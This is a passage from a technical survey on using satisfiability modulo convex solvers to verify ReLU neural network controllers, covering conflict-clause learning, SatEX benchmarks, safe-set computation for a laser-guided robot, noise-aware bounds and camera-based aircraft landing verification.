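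Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, prove a similar rule for separate queries about the same network. A conflict clause stays valid if the new query's input and output regions are each the same or smaller. They store the clauses in a SAT solver and use them to prune later searches in Marabou, an exact verifier for ReLU networks. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast on three kinds of task, such as finding how far an input can change before the network's answer changes. None of the tasks was a control loop, but control loops offer many chances to reuse clauses. A formula for three steps contains all the plant and network constraints of the formula for two, so any clause that doesn't depend on the target carries over. Sun and colleagues reuse clauses in a related way in their robot study, computing the conflicts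 of each start region once and applying them to every target.

### Four kinds of conflict clause

A conflict clause that mentions ℓ phases excludes one in every 2^ℓ phase assignments. The two-phase clause "not both active" excludes a quarter of them, while a clause with 20 phases excludes about one in a million. Short clauses are therefore much more useful, but finding them requires solving extra convex programs. Shoukry and colleagues describe four kinds of clause. In the table, N is the number of constraints in the failed program, and the IIS kind has two rows.

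| Clause | Convex programs | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | N |
| From the smallest IIS | exponential in N | the shortest possible |
| From any IIS | logarithmic in N, linear in the clause length | irreducible, but not always the shortest |
| Slack-based | logarithmic in N, linear in the clause length | between the shortest possible and N |
| Prefix-based | 1 | between the shortest possible and N |

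The trivial clause excludes the exact combination that has just failed. Generating it requires no convex program beyond the one the solver has already run, but in a ReLU formula it excludes only one phase assignment. A solver that learned only trivial clauses would enumerate all 2^M phase assignments.

The second kind comes from an irreducible infeasible set (IIS), an infeasible set of constraints that becomes feasible if any one of them is removed. A simple way to find one is to delete the constraints one at a time, putting a constraint back only if the rest become feasible without it. This requires solving N programs, one for each constraint. A faster method deletes half the constraints at once and tests smaller groups only where necessary. For a conflict between two constraints out of 160, it needs a few dozen programs rather than 160.

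An irreducible explanation is not necessarily the smallest. In round 1, the first explanation uses four constraints: the definitions of the two weighted sums and the two conditions that they are non-negative. The second is also irreducible but uses eight, including the plant equation and the target. To be certain of finding the smallest set, a solver may have to test every subset of the constraints, which takes exponential time. Shoukry and colleagues' 2017 paper gave this exponential complexity for IIS clauses in general. The 2018 version corrects this and gives it only for the smallest IIS.

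SatEX builds slack-based clauses using the result of the slack minimisation. A constraint with a non-zero slack belongs to some IIS, but the constraints with non-zero slacks do not always form a complete conflict. In round 1, one optimal solution has x = 0 and puts the whole slack of 1 on the condition that h2's weighted sum is non-negative, although that condition is satisfiable by itself. SatEX therefore starts with the constraint that has the smallest slack and adds the others one at a time, largest slack first, until the set becomes infeasible. The resulting set contains at least one IIS, possibly with some irrelevant constraints. Shoukry and colleagues justify this order with the conjecture that constraints with large slacks are likely to conflict with the one with the smallest. When many slacks are zero, as in round 1, the choice of the first constraint is largely arbitrary.

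It is often better to find a good clause quickly than to spend longer finding a perfect one. In Shoukry and colleagues' sensor experiments, IIS clauses often did no better than slack-based ones because of the time needed to compute them. *Optimising Cylindrical Algebraic Coverings for use in SMT* (2026) cites a similar finding for solvers that handle polynomial constraints, from a 2020 dissertation by Kremer, that a simple greedy method usually finds a nearly minimal clause quickly.

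Prefix-based clauses need an order on the constraints. The solver looks for the longest initial sequence of constraints that can hold together, and the clause then bans the combination of this sequence and the next constraint. To find it with a single convex program, Shoukry and colleagues add the condition

(s̄/δ)·(|s1| + … + |s(i−1)|) ≤ |si| for every i ≥ 2,

where s̄ is a precomputed bound on the total slack needed. Any slack on an early constraint forces much larger slacks on all later ones, so the optimiser keeps the early slacks at zero for as long as it can. The conflict is at the point where the running total first exceeds δ.

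The condition has a numerical weakness because the slacks it forces grow by a factor of about s̄/δ with each further constraint. If s̄ is 10 and δ is 0.001, a slack of 0.001 forces the next one to be at least 10, the one after that about 100,000, and the sixth about 10^17. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so it cannot represent such numbers accurately alongside a slack of 0.001. The method nevertheless performed well in the path-planning experiments described below.

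For ReLU loops, there is another way to find the conflicting constraints, because all the constraints are linear. By Farkas' lemma, when a linear program has no solution, one can multiply its constraints by suitable numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction. In round 1, adding z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 gives z1 + z2 ≥ 0, but adding z1 = x and z2 = −x − 1 gives z1 + z2 = −1. Constraints that don't appear in the sum are irrelevant to the conflict. A linear programming solver can produce the multipliers as it solves the program, so no further programs are needed.

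*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) builds a verifier on this principle. The verifier connects Marabou to a modern SAT solver, traces each infeasibility proof back to the phase decisions behind it, and turns these decisions into a conflict clause. The paper contrasts this with an earlier verifier that found conflicts by repeatedly calling a linear programming solver. CalCS had already used duality, which includes Farkas' lemma, to derive its explanations. The other methods are still useful for curved constraints, which a ReLU loop with polyhedral regions does not have.

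### Whether ReLU formulas have a useful order

The prefix-based method suits problems whose Boolean variables follow a natural sequence. Shoukry and colleagues define this property as follows. Take an assignment that satisfies φB, and permanently fix every Boolean variable that it makes false. The remaining formula must imply a chain

b1 ∧ (b1 → b2) ∧ (b2 → b3) ∧ …

in which each bi also implies its own convex constraint. In path planning, each variable might mean that the robot is in a certain region at a certain time. Once the solver has chosen a route and ruled out all the other regions, being in the first region forces the robot into the second, and so on. If the first three stages of the route are physically impossible, every route that begins in the same way is impossible too.

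Sun and colleagues' ReLU encoding does not have this property. Suppose an assignment makes three neurons active. Because their variables are true, the definition doesn't fix them. The remaining formula still allows each neuron to be inactive instead, so no chain follows. Shoukry and colleagues point out the same failure in their sensor problem, where b1 ∨ b2 implies no chain.

This failure is partly due to the encoding. An alternative encoding gives each neuron two variables, p for active and q for inactive, with the clause p ∨ q. The solver then chooses the active phase by setting q to false, and the clause forces p to be true. Every chosen phase is now forced, so the chain follows. But it follows for any order of the neurons, so the property doesn't help choose an order.

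The solver can also work without the property. If the first k constraints contradict each other, the clause that bans their combination is correct for any formula and any order, but it can be long. Suppose the two-neuron solver finds that "both active" is infeasible at the second step of an unrolling. An IIS clause mentions only the two phases at that step and excludes 4 of the 16 assignments. A prefix clause ordered by time also includes the two phases of the first step, so it excludes just 1. In a layer of 40 neurons, a conflict between the first and the last would produce a clause with 40 phases instead of 2. Time steps and layers have a natural order, but the neurons within a layer don't, so the prefix-based method suits ReLU formulas poorly, except perhaps for finding the earliest step at which a trajectory becomes impossible.

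### The SatEX experiments of 2017 and 2018

SatEX uses Z3, a general SMT solver from Microsoft, for the Boolean part and CPLEX, a commercial optimiser from IBM, for the convex part. Shoukry and colleagues compared it with Z3 alone as a conventional SMT solver and with CPLEX alone as a mixed-integer solver. They ran the comparison on a 2.5 GHz Intel Core i7 with 16 GB of memory and let CPLEX use up to four cores.

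Their best-known result comes from synthetic formulas. They took Boolean clauses from the 2014 SAT competition and attached randomly generated linear inequalities to some of the variables. The formulas had between 1,000 and 130,000 Boolean constraints, with at most 4,288 Boolean variables and 100 real ones. Mixed-integer solving was faster below about 15,000 Boolean constraints. Above that, SatEX was faster, by four to five orders of magnitude on the largest formulas. It was also more than one order of magnitude faster than Z3.

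These formulas test only part of the method. Shoukry and colleagues generated them so that the linear inequalities could always be satisfied together, so SatEX finished after one round without learning a conflict clause. The experiment mainly shows that a SAT solver handles large Boolean problems far better than a mixed-integer solver does. The same applies to nine unsatisfiable formulas, on which SatEX was about a hundred times faster than CPLEX and about as fast as Z3. Their Boolean clauses were already contradictory, so the SAT solver could prove them unsatisfiable without solving a convex program.

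In a third test, the number of Boolean constraints stayed at 7,000 while the number of real variables grew. Z3 reached the 600-second time limit beyond 1,500 real variables. SatEX was about twice as fast as CPLEX at first, but the gap narrowed as variables were added. Shoukry and colleagues expected this, because mixed-integer solvers such as CPLEX do well when the convex constraints dominate.

The more realistic experiments do exercise the conflict clauses. One reconstructs the state of a linear system when an attacker has corrupted an unknown subset of its sensors. The formula has one Boolean variable per sensor and limits how many can be true. SatEX was up to ten times faster than CPLEX, while Z3 exceeded 600 seconds in every case.

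Another problem is to steer a quadrotor with 14 state variables through a space 4 metres wide, 4 metres high and 6 to 15 metres long, divided into one-metre cubes, some of which are obstacles. SatEX with prefix-based clauses beat both CPLEX and SatEX with IIS clauses, and its lead over CPLEX grew with the length of the space. The 2018 paper also compares SatEX with two planners that explore the space by random sampling. With four state variables, one of them took 0.6 seconds and SatEX took 3.0. With six, SatEX took 4.6 seconds, while the two planners took 791 and 3,216. With eight or more, both planners took more than an hour, while SatEX took 76 seconds with twenty. When SatEX planned for several robots with four state variables each, its time rose from 0.3 seconds for two robots to about 1,230 for eight.

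None of these experiments involved a neural network. Sun and colleagues cite the 2018 results in favour of SMC over mixed-integer solvers, but they do not test a mixed-integer solver in their own robot experiments.

### Whether the advantage carries over to ReLU formulas

There are good reasons to doubt that SatEX's advantage carries over to ReLU formulas. SatEX won by the largest margins where the Boolean part of the formula was large and difficult, and a ReLU formula has almost no Boolean part. It has four clauses per neuron, none of which relates one neuron's phase to another's. Every phase assignment therefore satisfies φB at the start, and the SAT solver cannot rule any out until the convex programs supply conflicts. The formula is also fairly small for the benchmark. A network with 80 neurons unrolled over ten steps gives 3,200 clauses, well below the 15,000 at which SatEX overtook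 CPLEX, although the two kinds of clause are not directly comparable.

The two methods also simplify the problem in opposite ways. SMC begins by dropping the convex constraints and keeping the Boolean ones. A mixed-integer solver keeps all the linear constraints and lets each 0–1 variable take any value in between. For a neuron whose weighted sum z lies between zmin < 0 and zmax > 0, this relaxation still guarantees

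y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ zmax(z − zmin)/(zmax − zmin),

which confines the point (z, y) to a triangle. In a ReLU network most of the information is in the weights, so the relaxation preserves much more of it.

For the two-neuron query, a mixed-integer solver can prove with one linear program, before fixing any phase, that the target of −1.6 is out of reach, while SMC needed four programs. On the start region [−1, 1], the weighted sum of h1 lies between −1 and 1, so the relaxation gives h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2. Together with h2 ≥ 0, this makes x' = 1.5x − h1 + 2·h2 at least x − 0.5, which is never below −1.5.

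Deep networks make the problem worse. In Sun and colleagues' encoding, the output y of a neuron has no connection to its weighted sum z until the solver chooses a phase. If a conflict involves the sign of just one second-layer neuron, its clause must therefore include the phase of every first-layer neuron that feeds into that neuron with a non-zero weight. If one of those phases were left out, the corresponding first-layer output could take any value, positive or negative, and would remove the contradiction. With 40 such first-layer neurons, the clause has 41 phases and excludes fewer than one in a trillion assignments. Conflicts that involve several second-layer neurons can sometimes avoid this because the unknown outputs cancel, but there is no reason to expect that often. Consistent with this explanation, Sun and colleagues found that for networks with 62 neurons in total, the number of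 conflicts needed to map out one region rose from 1,692 with two hidden layers to 72,051 with three.

This weakness is in the encoding, and the SMC grammar allows a remedy. The inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z are linear and hold for every ReLU in both phases, so the formula can include them as unconditional constraints. In the two-neuron query, adding h2 ≥ 0 makes the phase of h2 irrelevant, because x' is at least −0.5 if h1 is active and at least −1.5 if it is inactive. Two clauses with one phase each, ¬b1 and b1, then settle the query. Adding the upper side of the triangle as well lets the first program prove the result, with no phases in the conflict. But the upper side requires valid bounds on z, and with wrong bounds the solver could miss a violation, as in a big-M encoding. Isac and colleagues include both inequalities and such bounds in *PICID*.

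SatEX checks the arithmetic only after the SAT solver has chosen a value for every Boolean variable. In *PICID*, the SAT solver passes its decisions to Marabou during the search, so Marabou can detect a conflict after a few phases are fixed and can also deduce the phases of other neurons. A conflict found after five decisions yields a clause with at most five phases, without a search for an IIS.

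Opinions differ on how much clause learning helps with neural networks. *DeepCDCL* (2024), which presents a verifier based on clause learning, acknowledges that until then the technique "has not been well suited for neural network verification". Isac and colleagues note that most modern verifiers are not built around a SAT solver, and the usual alternative is branch and bound, which splits on phases and bounds the network's output in each case. By contrast, in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) report that their verifier NeuralSAT brings clear benefits on difficult benchmarks. NeuralSAT learns conflict clauses much as SatEX does, but its theory solver uses over-approximations of the network instead of exact convex programs.

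## The laser-guided robot: from single steps to a set of safe starting states

The main application of SMC to a control loop is the robot study that Sun and colleagues released as a preprint in 2018 and presented at a conference in 2019. They use the one-step formula once for each pair of regions between which the robot might move, and collect the answers in a graph. A backward search through the graph then gives a set of starting states from which the robot stays safe indefinitely.

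### The robot and its scanner

The robot moves in a flat workspace with straight walls and polygonal obstacles. Its state follows x' = Ax + Bu. The first two entries of x are its position p, and the others may be velocities. A laser scanner sends out N beams evenly spaced over a full circle and measures the distance r along each beam to the nearest wall or obstacle. The network receives only this scan, as 2N inputs. Each beam, at angle θ, contributes the pair (r cos θ, r sin θ), which is the position of the hit point relative to the robot.

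The model assumes that the readings are exact and that the scanner always faces the same way, as on a quadrotor that holds its yaw angle constant. Leaving the workspace counts as a collision. The safety condition applies only at the time steps, so a fast robot that crosses a thin obstacle between two steps still counts as safe.

### Why the scan is affine inside a region

The scan is a complicated function of position, because a beam can hit one obstacle from here and another from slightly further along. But as long as a beam keeps hitting the same straight edge, its reading is affine. Suppose the edge lies on the line n·z = c, and let e = (cos θ, sin θ) be the direction of the beam. The hit point is p + re, and it must lie on the line, so

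r = (c − n·p)/(n·e).

Because the robot's heading is fixed, the denominator is constant and r is an affine function of p. If the robot turned, e would change with the state, and the division would make the reading nonlinear.

Sun and colleagues call a region imaging-adapted if each beam hits the same line segment from every position p in the region. Within such a region, the scan for beam k is dk = Pk·p + Qk, where Pk and Qk are constant. In the SMC formula, this linear equation connects the plant to the first layer of the network.

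Suppose a room is 10 metres wide and a box 3 metres high stands on its lower wall, between 6 and 8 metres from the left wall. The robot is at (p1, p2), to the left of the box, and one beam points right. When p2 is below 3, the beam hits the box and the reading is 6 − p1. When p2 is above 3, the beam hits the far wall and the reading is 10 − p1. Both formulas are affine, but they differ, so one region has to end at p2 = 3. At p1 = 2, for example, the reading jumps from 4 to 8 as the robot moves up past the top of the box. Unlike the loops described so far, the closed loop with a scanner can therefore jump at the border between two pieces.

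### How the cuts are made

A beam switches from one edge to another only when it passes a corner. The positions from which a given beam hits a given corner form a line that starts at the corner and runs opposite to the beam. In the example, this is the horizontal line from the top left corner of the box to the left wall. The algorithm therefore draws this line from every corner, for every beam angle, and stops it at the first wall or obstacle.

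The lines and the obstacle edges together divide the workspace into regions. The algorithm finds the crossing points with a plane sweep, a standard method that moves an imaginary line across the plane and compares only segments that are neighbours along it. The algorithm then follows the segments, always taking the rightmost turn, until it has traced the outline of every region. With M segments and I crossings, the running time is proportional to (M + I) log M.

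For a workspace with 12 corners, Sun and colleagues report the following.

| Beams | Regions | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 137 | 0.03 |
| 38 | 2,418 | 0.54 |
| 120 | 23,347 | 8.1 |
| 218 | 76,337 | 37 |
| 298 | 142,487 | 87 |

With 8 or 10 corners the numbers are somewhat lower. The last row has more beams than the 270 the study gives for real scanners, so the cutting itself takes little computation even at realistic beam counts.

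In the figures Sun and colleagues report, the number of regions grows roughly as the square of the number of beams, although they write that it grows exponentially with the number of beams and corners. When the number of beams rises from 38 to 298, a factor of 7.8, the number of regions rises by a factor of 59. Growth can't be much faster than this, because M segments can cut a plane into at most about M² pieces. The exponential growth comes from the rest of the state.

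### From regions to a graph

Position is only part of the state, so the method also divides the range of every other state variable into intervals of length ε. Each node of the graph combines one workspace region with one interval for each of these variables. If the robot has two velocities and each has ten intervals, 2,418 regions become 241,800 nodes. With four variables besides position, each with ten intervals, there are about 24 million nodes.

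The algorithm first draws an edge between every pair of nodes. For each pair, it then uses the SMC solver to check whether any state in the first node can move to a state in the second in one step, and it deletes the edge if the formula is unsatisfiable. If a query times out, the edge can stay, which may make the final safe set smaller but can't make it wrong.

Most pairs are too far apart for the robot to get from one to the other in one step. To avoid checking them all separately, the algorithm makes a second, coarser set of regions using only a few of the beams, which Sun and colleagues call primary beams. It tests each node against the coarse regions first. If no state in the node can reach a coarse region, that one query eliminates the edges to all the small regions inside it. Otherwise, the algorithm tests those small regions too. The coarse regions work only as targets, because the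 formula needs a single affine equation for the scan at the start of the step but not at the end.

The finished graph is a finite abstraction of the loop, connected to it by a simulation relation. Here this means that every state belongs to some node, and whenever the loop moves from x to x', the graph has an edge from a node containing x to a node containing x'. Every real trajectory therefore follows a path in the graph. The graph may have paths that no trajectory follows, so the method can reject safe starting states.

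The relation also depends on the loop never leaving the chosen state space, because the graph has no node for states outside it. If this can't be guaranteed, the graph needs an unsafe node called "outside", and the edges into it need to be checked as well.

### Searching backwards from the obstacles

The last stage needs no solver. The algorithm marks every node that contains a collision state as unsafe. It then marks every node with an edge to an unsafe node, and repeats this until a round adds nothing new. The process must end because the graph is finite. The remaining nodes make up the safe set.

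The two-neuron loop can illustrate the whole procedure, with the network taking the state as input instead of a laser scan. Let the state space be [−2, 1], which the loop never leaves, and let every state at or below −1.2 be unsafe. Dividing the state space into intervals of length 0.5 gives a graph with six nodes.

| Node | States | Edges to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 ≤ x < −1.5 | B, C | unsafe at the start |
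| B | −1.5 ≤ x < −1 | B | unsafe at the start |
| C | −1 ≤ x < −0.5 | B, C | unsafe after round 1 |
| D | −0.5 ≤ x < 0 | C, D | unsafe after round 2 |
| E | 0 ≤ x < 0.5 | E | safe |
| F | 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | E, F | safe |

Round 3 adds nothing, so the safe set is [0, 1]. In this case it is also the largest possible safe set, since every negative start eventually leads below −1.2.

Each query covers a single step, but the result holds for unlimited time. A safe node has edges only to other safe nodes, because otherwise the search would have marked it. The union of the safe nodes is therefore an inductive invariant. Sun and colleagues prove that every robot trajectory starting in the computed set is safe, and note that the set may not be the largest one.

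### Collecting conflicts in advance

A node can have thousands of possible targets, so Sun and colleagues first compute the conflicts that its queries share. For each region, they give the solver a smaller formula that omits the plant equation and the target, and it finds every phase assignment that some position in the region produces. During this search the solver learns conflict clauses, each derived from an irreducible infeasible set, and the algorithm adds these clauses to every later query from the same region.

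To list all feasible assignments, the solver also has to exclude each one after finding it. An implementation must keep these exclusions out of later queries, where they would hide real behaviour.

After this pre-processing, the SAT solver can produce only feasible assignments. Sun and colleagues ran the procedure on one region for 29 networks. The table gives a selection of the results.

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Feasible assignments | Conflicts | Time (seconds) |
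|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 11 | 60 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 102 | 68 | 364 | 43 |
| 1 | 302 | 383 | 1,761 | 656 |
| 1 | 702 | 1,722 | 6,521 | 8,813 |
| 2 | 62 | 35 | 1,692 | 53 |
| 2 | 102 | 58 | 5,629 | 293 |
| 2 | 182 | 152 | 44,773 | 12,533 |
| 3 | 32 | 5 | 319 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 47 | 7 | 5,506 | 149 |
| 3 | 62 | 45 | 72,051 | 12,620 |
| 4 | 42 | 5 | 1,328 | 90 |

Sun and colleagues emphasise the first row, where only 11 of 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) assignments are feasible. But their neuron counts seem to include two output neurons, which have no phase. For example, they describe the network with 82 neurons as having two layers of 40. If the counts do include the output neurons, the network in the first row has only 30 neurons with a phase, which gives 2^30 (about 1.1 billion) assignments.

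Even so, the reduction is less surprising than the comparison makes it look. Inside one region, the scan depends only on the robot's position, which has two coordinates. Each first-layer neuron changes phase along a straight line, and 30 lines cut a plane into at most 466 pieces. A network with one hidden layer of 30 neurons therefore has at most 466 feasible assignments in any region, whatever its weights. For 700 neurons the limit is about 245,000, and the solver found 1,722. The limit would be much higher for a controller that also received velocities, because more of its inputs would vary independently.

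Adding layers increases solving time far more than widening a layer does. A network with 702 neurons in one layer took about 8,800 seconds, while one with 62 neurons in three layers took about 12,600. At 102 neurons, adding a second layer raised the number of conflicts from 364 to 5,629, although the number of feasible assignments fell slightly. Sun and colleagues explain that conflicts in early layers rule out more assignments than conflicts in later ones. This is consistent with the fact that later conflicts usually need longer clauses.

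The number of feasible assignments and the running time also depend on the region. For the network with two layers of 40 neurons, eight regions of the workspace had between 3 and 55 feasible assignments, and processing each region took between 54 and 216 seconds. Larger regions generally had more feasible assignments.

### Checking the edges

A single edge check is usually fast with the stored conflicts but rarely finishes within the one-hour limit without them. The table lists the edge-check and pre-processing times, in seconds, for those of the 17 networks where Sun and colleagues report both.

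| Hidden layers | Neurons | Pre-processing | Edge check with stored conflicts | Edge check without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | not reported | 0.51 | 50 |
| 1 | 102 | 43 | 7.2 | over 3,600 |
| 2 | 22 | 1.3 | 0.11 | 16 |
| 2 | 82 | 108 | 2.6 | over 3,600 |
| 2 | 142 | 2,098 | 0.76 | over 3,600 |
| 2 | 182 | 12,533 | 194 | over 3,600 |
| 3 | 32 | 5.7 | 0.39 | 389 |
| 3 | 47 | 149 | 0.90 | over 3,600 |
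| 3 | 62 | 12,620 | 59 | over 3,600 |

Without stored conflicts, the runs finished for only three of the 17 networks, and for these three, using stored conflicts was between about 100 and 1,000 times faster. The edge-check times cannot include pre-processing, because for the network with 62 neurons in three layers, the check took 59 seconds and the pre-processing took more than three hours.

Pre-processing still saves time overall. For the two small networks in the table that finished both with and without it, it saves more time than it takes by the first check. For the slowest network, it does so after at most four checks, since each check would otherwise take more than an hour, and every node has far more than four possible targets.

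Oddly, for the network with 32 neurons in three layers, the solver took 389 seconds to check one edge from scratch but only 5.7 seconds to find every feasible assignment in a region. The formula for the edge check contains everything in the formula for the region, plus the plant equation and the target. A likely reason is that the extra constraints give the solver more ways to explain a failure. Explanations that involve the target tend to be long, because whether the robot reaches it depends on u, which depends on every neuron in the last hidden layer. Leaving the target out forces the solver to learn short clauses about the network first.

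### No safe set for a whole workspace

The preprint and the conference version contain the same four tables of results: one for the cutting, two for pre-processing and one for single edges. The experiments test parts of the method, but neither version reports a set of safe starting states computed for a whole workspace. The experiments also don't test a mixed-integer solver on the network formulas.

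Based on the published times, a complete run would be feasible, taking roughly 13 hours for the network with two layers of 40 neurons and the smallest workspace in the study, which has 111 regions. This estimate assumes that the robot's state is only its position. Pre-processing would take about four hours at the average time for the eight regions above. Checking the graph's 12,210 possible edges between different regions would take another nine hours at 2.6 seconds each.

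With 38 beams and 2,418 regions, pre-processing would take three and a half days. Checking all 5.8 million edges one by one would take about half a year on one computer. The coarse targets would reduce the number of checks, and the checks are independent, so many computers could share them. But including velocities would multiply the number of nodes by 100 or more, and the number of pairs by the square of that factor. The study doesn't report how many queries the coarse targets save, so it is hard to tell how large a workspace the method can handle in practice.

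### Adding Gaussian noise

A separate group at Duke University, Shiqi Sun and colleagues, extended the method in 2021 to a robot with random disturbances:

x' = Ax + Bu + w, where w is Gaussian noise.

Because the noise is unbounded, almost every node can reach almost every other with some small probability. Each edge is therefore labelled with an upper bound on the probability of that move, and the bound holds for every state in the starting cell.

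SMC cannot compute probabilities, but a change to the target region gets round this. Without noise, the next state would be the mean X' = Ax + Bu, and the real next state is scattered around it. Suppose that the target cell has the inequalities a·x ≤ b, one for each face. The probability of landing in the cell is at most the probability of satisfying any single one of them. For a threshold q, the Duke group collect all means X' for which every single inequality holds with probability at least q. If s is the standard deviation of a·w and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, each condition becomes

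a·X' ≤ b − s·Φ⁻¹(q).

This is again a linear inequality. For q below one half, Φ⁻¹(q) is negative, so each face moves outwards and the target grows. If the formula with this new target is unsatisfiable, no starting state in the first cell reaches the original target with probability q or more.

A binary search then finds the smallest useful q. Suppose the two-neuron loop has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, starts in [−1, 1] and has the target x' ≤ −2. The lowest possible mean is −1.5.

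| q | New target for the mean | Formula | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | X' ≤ −2 | unsatisfiable | the probability is below 0.5 |
| 0.25 | X' ≤ −1.66 | unsatisfiable | below 0.25 |
| 0.125 | X' ≤ −1.42 | satisfiable | 0.125 is too low |
| 0.1875 | X' ≤ −1.56 | unsatisfiable | below 0.1875 |

The search converges to 0.159, which is the exact value here because the target has only one face. It needs seven queries per edge to reach a precision of 0.01.

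### From edges to a horizon

The group combine the edges step by step. Let P̂k(i) be an upper bound on the probability that a robot starting in cell i is in an unsafe state k steps later. It is 1 for k = 0 if the cell contains an unsafe state, and 0 otherwise. Then

P̂k+1(i) = Σj P̂(i, j)·P̂k(j),

where P̂(i, j) is the bound on the edge from i to j. This probability refers to step k alone. To count robots that collide earlier and then move on, one would keep the bound for unsafe cells at 1 throughout.

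The sum can be very loose because each edge bound holds for the worst start in the cell, and different edges can have different worst starts. The bounds on the edges leaving one cell may therefore add up to much more than 1. Sun and colleagues describe three remedies.

Merging applies to target cells that lie far apart. If two targets don't overlap when enlarged using a small threshold p, no single start is likely to reach both. The bound for reaching either one is the larger of the two edge bounds plus p (or 2p, if that is larger). For example, with p = 0.05, two targets with bounds of 0.9 each merge into a cell with a bound of 0.95, whereas they would contribute 1.8 to an unweighted sum. The algorithm merges two cells only if this lowers the final result.

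Normalisation uses the fact that true probabilities add up to 1. Starting with the most dangerous target, the algorithm gives each target up to its full edge bound until the total reaches 1. Suppose three targets have edge bounds of 0.6 each and probabilities of later harm of 1, 0.5 and 0. The plain sum gives 0.9, while normalisation gives 0.6·1 + 0.4·0.5 = 0.8.

The algorithm refines the starting cell by splitting it. For a given edge, the last satisfiable query returns a start close to the worst case. The algorithm cuts the cell with a plane perpendicular to the line from this start to its next mean, then shifts the plane so that all the bad starts lie on one side. The part on the other side gets a lower bound.

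The test used a point robot whose network directly sets its displacement at each step, with 32 neurons in three hidden layers and regions cut by the 2018 method. For horizons of 3, 6 and 9 steps, the bounds were tighter than those from a method for stochastic systems that Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta published in 2015. The group also simulated about 10,000 trajectories from one cell. All their bounds were above the simulated collision frequency, and the bounds with both merging and splitting came closest, but the gap widened as the horizon grew. Part of the gap would remain even with perfect bounds, because the simulation averages over starting states in the cell, whereas the bound covers the worst one.

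### Landing an aircraft by camera

Shoukry's group moved from laser scanners to cameras. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) verifies a network that lands an aircraft using black-and-white images of the runway. A camera is harder to model than a scanner with a fixed heading because perspective projection divides by distance, and partitioning the space into regions does not make that operation affine.

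They solve this by changing coordinates. They describe the aircraft by where the ends of a runway edge appear in the image, plus one product term, instead of by altitude, distance and pitch. A pixel is lit if the line between these points crosses the pixel's border. This test only compares the signs of linear expressions, which a few ReLUs can do. The camera becomes a ReLU network with hand-chosen weights, which they attach to the front of the controller. It needs 68 neurons per pixel for each runway edge, or 17,408 per edge for a 16 × 16 image, while the controller has only two layers of 128 neurons. At 640 × 480 pixels, the camera network would have over 20 million neurons per edge.

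In the new coordinates the aircraft's dynamics are nonlinear, so they no longer fit into an SMC formula. Santa Cruz and Shoukry treat the plant and the network separately:

1. They divide the state space into 4,096 cubes and assume that within each cube the network's output stays within μ of its output at the centre.
2. They build a graph from the next state of each centre, enlarged by a bound on how far other starts in the cube can drift from it.
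3. A SAT solver checks whether the graph is safe for 20 steps. They repeat this with larger values of μ, from 0.1 up to 1.1.
4. PeregriNN, a ReLU verifier from the same group, checks for each cube that the network really stays within μ.

The last step checks a plain input–output property, so any neural network verifier can do it. But output ranges are loose, and some of that looseness carries over to the graph. The small cubes limit this looseness, though Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that the method is sound but not complete.

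Building and checking the graph took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds for each value of μ. Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the network satisfies its specification and that PeregriNN needed 76 seconds per cube on average. They show timings for 100 random cubes and for cubes 1 to 500. At the same average, all 4,096 cubes would take about three and a half days. The time step is 0.1 seconds, so 20 steps cover two seconds of flight, or 50 metres, whereas the robot study's backward search has no time limit.

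The group next certified the perception instead of the loop. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) uses the camera network to compute which pixels the runway can occupy for each of 27 small regions of the state space. A filter removes all other pixels and tests whether the rest form a runway. The region that passes the test must contain the aircraft. If a separate neural estimator places the aircraft outside that region, the region's centre replaces the estimate. The guarantee holds only if nothing else in view looks like a runway and no stray pixels lie close to the real runway.

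They tested the filter on 1,320 images of a model runway, taken at 640 × 480 pixels with a real event camera, which records changes in brightness. Preparing the 27 regions took about nine hours. In the two examples they describe in detail, the estimation errors were within the certified bound. A full proof for the landing would still have to combine this bound with the controller and the aircraft's dynamics.

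## What soundness and completeness guarantee, and at which level

Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), who present their own verification tool in *NNV*, call SMC very promising for neural controllers with discrete-time linear plants because it "provides both soundness and completeness properties in verification". They cite the robot study for this claim.

A single SMC query is sound and complete if the solver calculates exactly. The robot study's set of safe starting states is not guaranteed to be complete, because the graph used to compute it can exclude safe states.

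### One query in exact arithmetic

For a ReLU loop with polyhedral regions, the convex programs in an SMC query are linear. If the coefficients are rational, the simplex method can solve these programs exactly by using fractions instead of floating-point numbers. The search then always ends with a correct answer, whether satisfiable or unsatisfiable, so the query is sound and complete for the modelled loop over its horizon.

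SatEX's slack test would fall slightly short of this even without rounding, because it treats a strict inequality as met on its boundary. In the two-neuron loop with start region [−1, 1] and target x' < −1.5, the lowest next state is exactly −1.5, so the loop never reaches the target. But an arbitrarily small slack satisfies the constraints, so the test's minimum is zero and the solver returns "satisfiable". An exact solver can avoid this by replacing each strict inequality f(x) < 0 with f(x) + t ≤ 0 and maximising t. The strict inequalities can all hold only if the maximum is above zero.

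### What a tolerance changes

Shoukry and colleagues use a floating-point optimiser, so they prove a weaker property called δ-completeness, adapted from work by Gao and colleagues. A δ-relaxation of a formula replaces each inequality f(x) ≤ 0 or f(x) < 0 with f(x) ≤ δi, and each equation h(x) = 0 with |h(x)| ≤ δi, where the δi are non-negative and add up to at most δ. A formula is δ-satisfiable if at least one of its δ-relaxations has a solution.

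A δ-complete solver always terminates. It returns "unsatisfiable" only if the original formula has no solution, and "satisfiable" only if the formula is δ-satisfiable. For formulas without strict inequalities, the permitted answers depend on the smallest total slack that any phase assignment needs.

| Smallest total slack | Original formula | Permitted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | satisfiable | "satisfiable" |
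| above 0 but at most δ | unsatisfiable | either |
| above δ | unsatisfiable | "unsatisfiable" |

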